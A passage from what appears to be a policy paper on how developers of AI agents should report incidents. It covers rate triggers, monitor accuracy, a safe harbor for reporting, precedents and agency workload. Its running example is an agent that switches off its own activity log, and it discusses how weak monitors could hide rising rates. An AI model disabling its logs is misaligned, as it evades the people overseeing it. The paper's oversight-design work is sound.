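The Poisson model assumes that one event does not make another more likely. In practice, a single faulty software update might cause several missing logs. If every cause produced a cluster of exactly four events, the developer would expect five clusters a month, and 32 events would mean eight clusters. The chance of at least eight is 13%, so false alarms would be about 16 times as common as the model predicts.

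Counting clusters corrects the arithmetic. With five expected, the 1% trigger is 12 clusters, or 48 events. But a developer could then avoid reports by attributing every event to one cause, and 32 missing logs at a single customer might be important even if they share a cause. The draft still requires a short notice at 32 events, giving the number of events and clusters. If there are fewer than 12 clusters and the reviewer agrees that they are real, the listing stays in force.

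#### Better detection

A better monitor can also set off the trigger. Suppose the original monitor caught half of all missing logs, so the true rate was 4 per 10,000 when the developer listed 2. A new monitor that catches 80% would find 32 events a month on average. The trigger would go off about half the time, although the agent had not changed.

A rule like that would discourage developers from improving their monitors. The draft lets a developer run its old and new monitors on the same sessions for a month. If the old one detects 20 events and the new one detects 32, the developer restates the listed rate as 3.2 per 10,000 and keeps its exemption. The comparison requires stored activity logs, which Ezell and colleagues already recommend keeping for investigators.

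A worse monitor is more dangerous because it could hide a real increase. If the true rate doubled while the share of events caught fell from 50% to 25%, the count would stay at 20. The developer should therefore plant known gaps in test logs and report the share its monitor finds with its quarterly totals.

#### Rates that are stable but too high

The trigger detects only changes in a behavior's rate, so it would miss a rate that was unacceptable from the start. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that share stayed constant, the trigger would never go off. They point to the Bank of England, which has firms decide in advance at what point a disruption becomes intolerable. An AI reviewer could likewise refuse to list a behavior above a certain rate, so the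 developer would have to fix it or keep reporting it individually.

### A safe harbor for exploration

The clauses so far make each discovery more work for the developer. A compulsory $30,000 listing would have been enough to stop the test in the earlier example, which is another reason to keep listing optional. The draft adds four provisions to protect exploration:

- **Minimum search:** every month, the developer screens a random sample of ordinary sessions, as well as running purpose-built tests.
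- **Confidential reports:** the first report of a new behavior stays confidential, and the agency removes the developer's name before it warns other companies.
- **Limits on punishment:** if the developer reports within 15 days, the agency cannot fine it for the behavior it reported, and nobody can use the report against it in court.
- **No protection for concealment:** a developer loses these protections if it knowingly misses the deadline, misleads the agency or deletes logs to avoid a finding.

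To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behavior that occurs at rate p, the developer must screen about 3/p sessions each month. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that is 30,000 sessions, or 37,500 if the monitor misses a fifth of cases. Software can do most of the screening. But for a behavior that occurs once in a million sessions, the sample would need 3 million, so a minimum search will not find the rarest hazards.

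Unlike Representative Moran's bill, the draft makes clear that the limits on punishment do not stop the agency from ordering repairs or restricting a model on the basis of a report. People the model has harmed can still sue, using other evidence.

Aviation provides the most encouraging precedent. Wei and Heim describe a voluntary system in which airline staff report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim also cite a survey of doctors in which 72% said that protection from legal discovery would make them more likely to report incidents.

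An American copy for railroads did much worse. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Both systems were voluntary and relied on individual employees, so neither shows how AI companies would respond to protection attached to a legal duty. Wei and Heim also found that few systems manage to both encourage learning and hold companies accountable. So it might be better to send near misses to a body with no power to punish, and only serious behavior to the regulator.

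Developers could misuse the safe harbor by reporting everything in vague terms to gain immunity, which would be another form of notice-dumping. Protection should therefore cover only behavior that the report describes specifically. Developers might also keep fewer records. Wei and Heim cite research showing that companies sometimes do this when they fear that documents will be used against them in court. Limiting the safe harbor to developers that keep their logs for a set period would reduce that temptation, though stored logs contain customers' private data and need safeguards.

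Drug trial rules give companies a modest legal assurance that reporting a suspected reaction is not an admission that the drug caused it. An AI reporting rule could use almost the same wording.

### Which clauses have a track record

Regulators have tried most of these clauses somewhere, but nobody has tried them together or applied them to AI.

| Clause | Closest precedent | What is new |
|---|---|---|
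| Name the behavior and its severity | US drug rules | Adding the conditions that produce it |
| State the rate | EU device law | Treating the rate as a ceiling |
| Observed evidence, separate list | European drug trials | Little |
| Always-report list | World Health Organization; European drug trials | The choice of AI behaviors |
| Later events only | British drug trials | One combined report for old events |
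| Automatic expiry | None | The whole clause |
| No transfer to a new model | US drug trials, which ignore warnings about a whole class of drugs | Ending listings after updates |
| Outside review | British drug trials; EU device law, after the event | The test with two readers |
| Totals for listed events | EU device law; FDA malfunction summaries | Breakdown by type of system |
| Trigger for rising rates | EU device law; an FDA rule that it revoked | The fixed 1% level and checks on the monitor |
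| Minimum search | None for ordinary AI sessions | The sample size |
| Limits on punishment | Aviation and rail reporting | Extending them to a developer's compulsory reports |

A precedent shows that a clause is workable, not that it prevents harm.

### How the draft compares with simpler rules

Suppose the agent runs 100,000 sessions a month and switches off its log in 20 of them, and the agency considers each case serious. The table compares the draft with three alternatives: a disclosure-relative threshold with no extra conditions, a severity threshold, and a rule that requires only a report every six months.

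| | Disclosure-relative threshold alone | Severity threshold alone | Draft rule | Periodic reports alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | No reports if a vague warning counts | 240 a year, or 12 if the agency accepts monthly totals | The first events, then 4 totals a year and an occasional false alarm | 2 a year |
| Where bad news could be buried | In a vague or very long system card | Among nearly identical reports | In a long annex, if reviewers are careless | In a long document |
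| If the known hazard doubles | No report | The agency can see it in the counts | 91% chance of a report after the first month | Readers may learn of it up to six months later |
| Incentive to test | Little deterrent, unless a finding voids the vague warning | Strong deterrent if reports are costly | Some deterrent, which the safe harbor reduces, plus a required minimum | Little deterrent, but no reason to look |

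The draft does much better than an unconditional exemption. Its advantage over a severity threshold with monthly totals is smaller, because both would reveal a rising rate. The draft also gives customers a precise description of the behavior and the developer a reason to write one, but it needs competent reviewers. An agency without them should choose the severity threshold, accept monthly totals and add the safe harbor.

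### Cost and secrecy

At the earlier figure of $30,000 each, 30 listings would cost a developer about $900,000 a year. That is less than 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which the state laws' heavier duties begin. A small company would find the cost harder to bear, but it probably has fewer events and can report them individually.

Competitors could learn from a listing, especially from the number of sessions, which shows how much customers use a product. The public version can give the rate, and only the agency needs to see the number of sessions. Details of training or internal software can go in a confidential appendix. EU device law also gives regulators more access than it gives the public. The agency should check what developers withhold. Wei and Heim describe manufacturers that used court orders and confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public.

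Attackers might also use the list. If an agent switches off its log whenever disk space runs low, an intruder could fill the disk on purpose. Software companies handle this risk by withholding the details until they have a fix. Wei and Heim point out that AI faults are often harder to repair, since they occur with some probability and a developer may not be able to patch them in the model itself. A developer that waits for a fix might therefore never release the details.

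The draft lets a developer withhold dangerous conditions from the public for 90 days, the period that Google's Project Zero allows for fixing software flaws. The agency receives them immediately. After 90 days, the developer must either publish the conditions or give up the exemption and report each event confidentially. Some conditions, such as a method of getting a model to help with a weapon, should stay secret for longer, and these belong on the always-report list anyway.

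### Whether an agency could cope

If 20 developers each filed 30 listings a year, reviewers would have 600 to read. At two working days per listing, that would occupy five or six people full time. The frequency trigger would also send the agency about 58 false alarms a year. This workload is manageable, though people who can judge such listings are scarce and AI companies pay them well.

A lack of shared definitions may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of staff. One developer might count a day's work by an agent as one session and another as 50, so their rates would differ by a factor of 50 for the same behavior. Gomez and colleagues warn that without common categories and continuous monitoring, developers will in effect set their own baselines. They also think reliable baselines will require data from several companies over a long period.

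An agency could start with the parts that need no baseline: the always-report list, the quarterly totals and the safe harbor. After a year or two of totals, it would know which behaviors are common and how developers count them, and could begin accepting listings. Until then, developers would have to report all serious behavior, and the agency should let them combine repeated events into one report.
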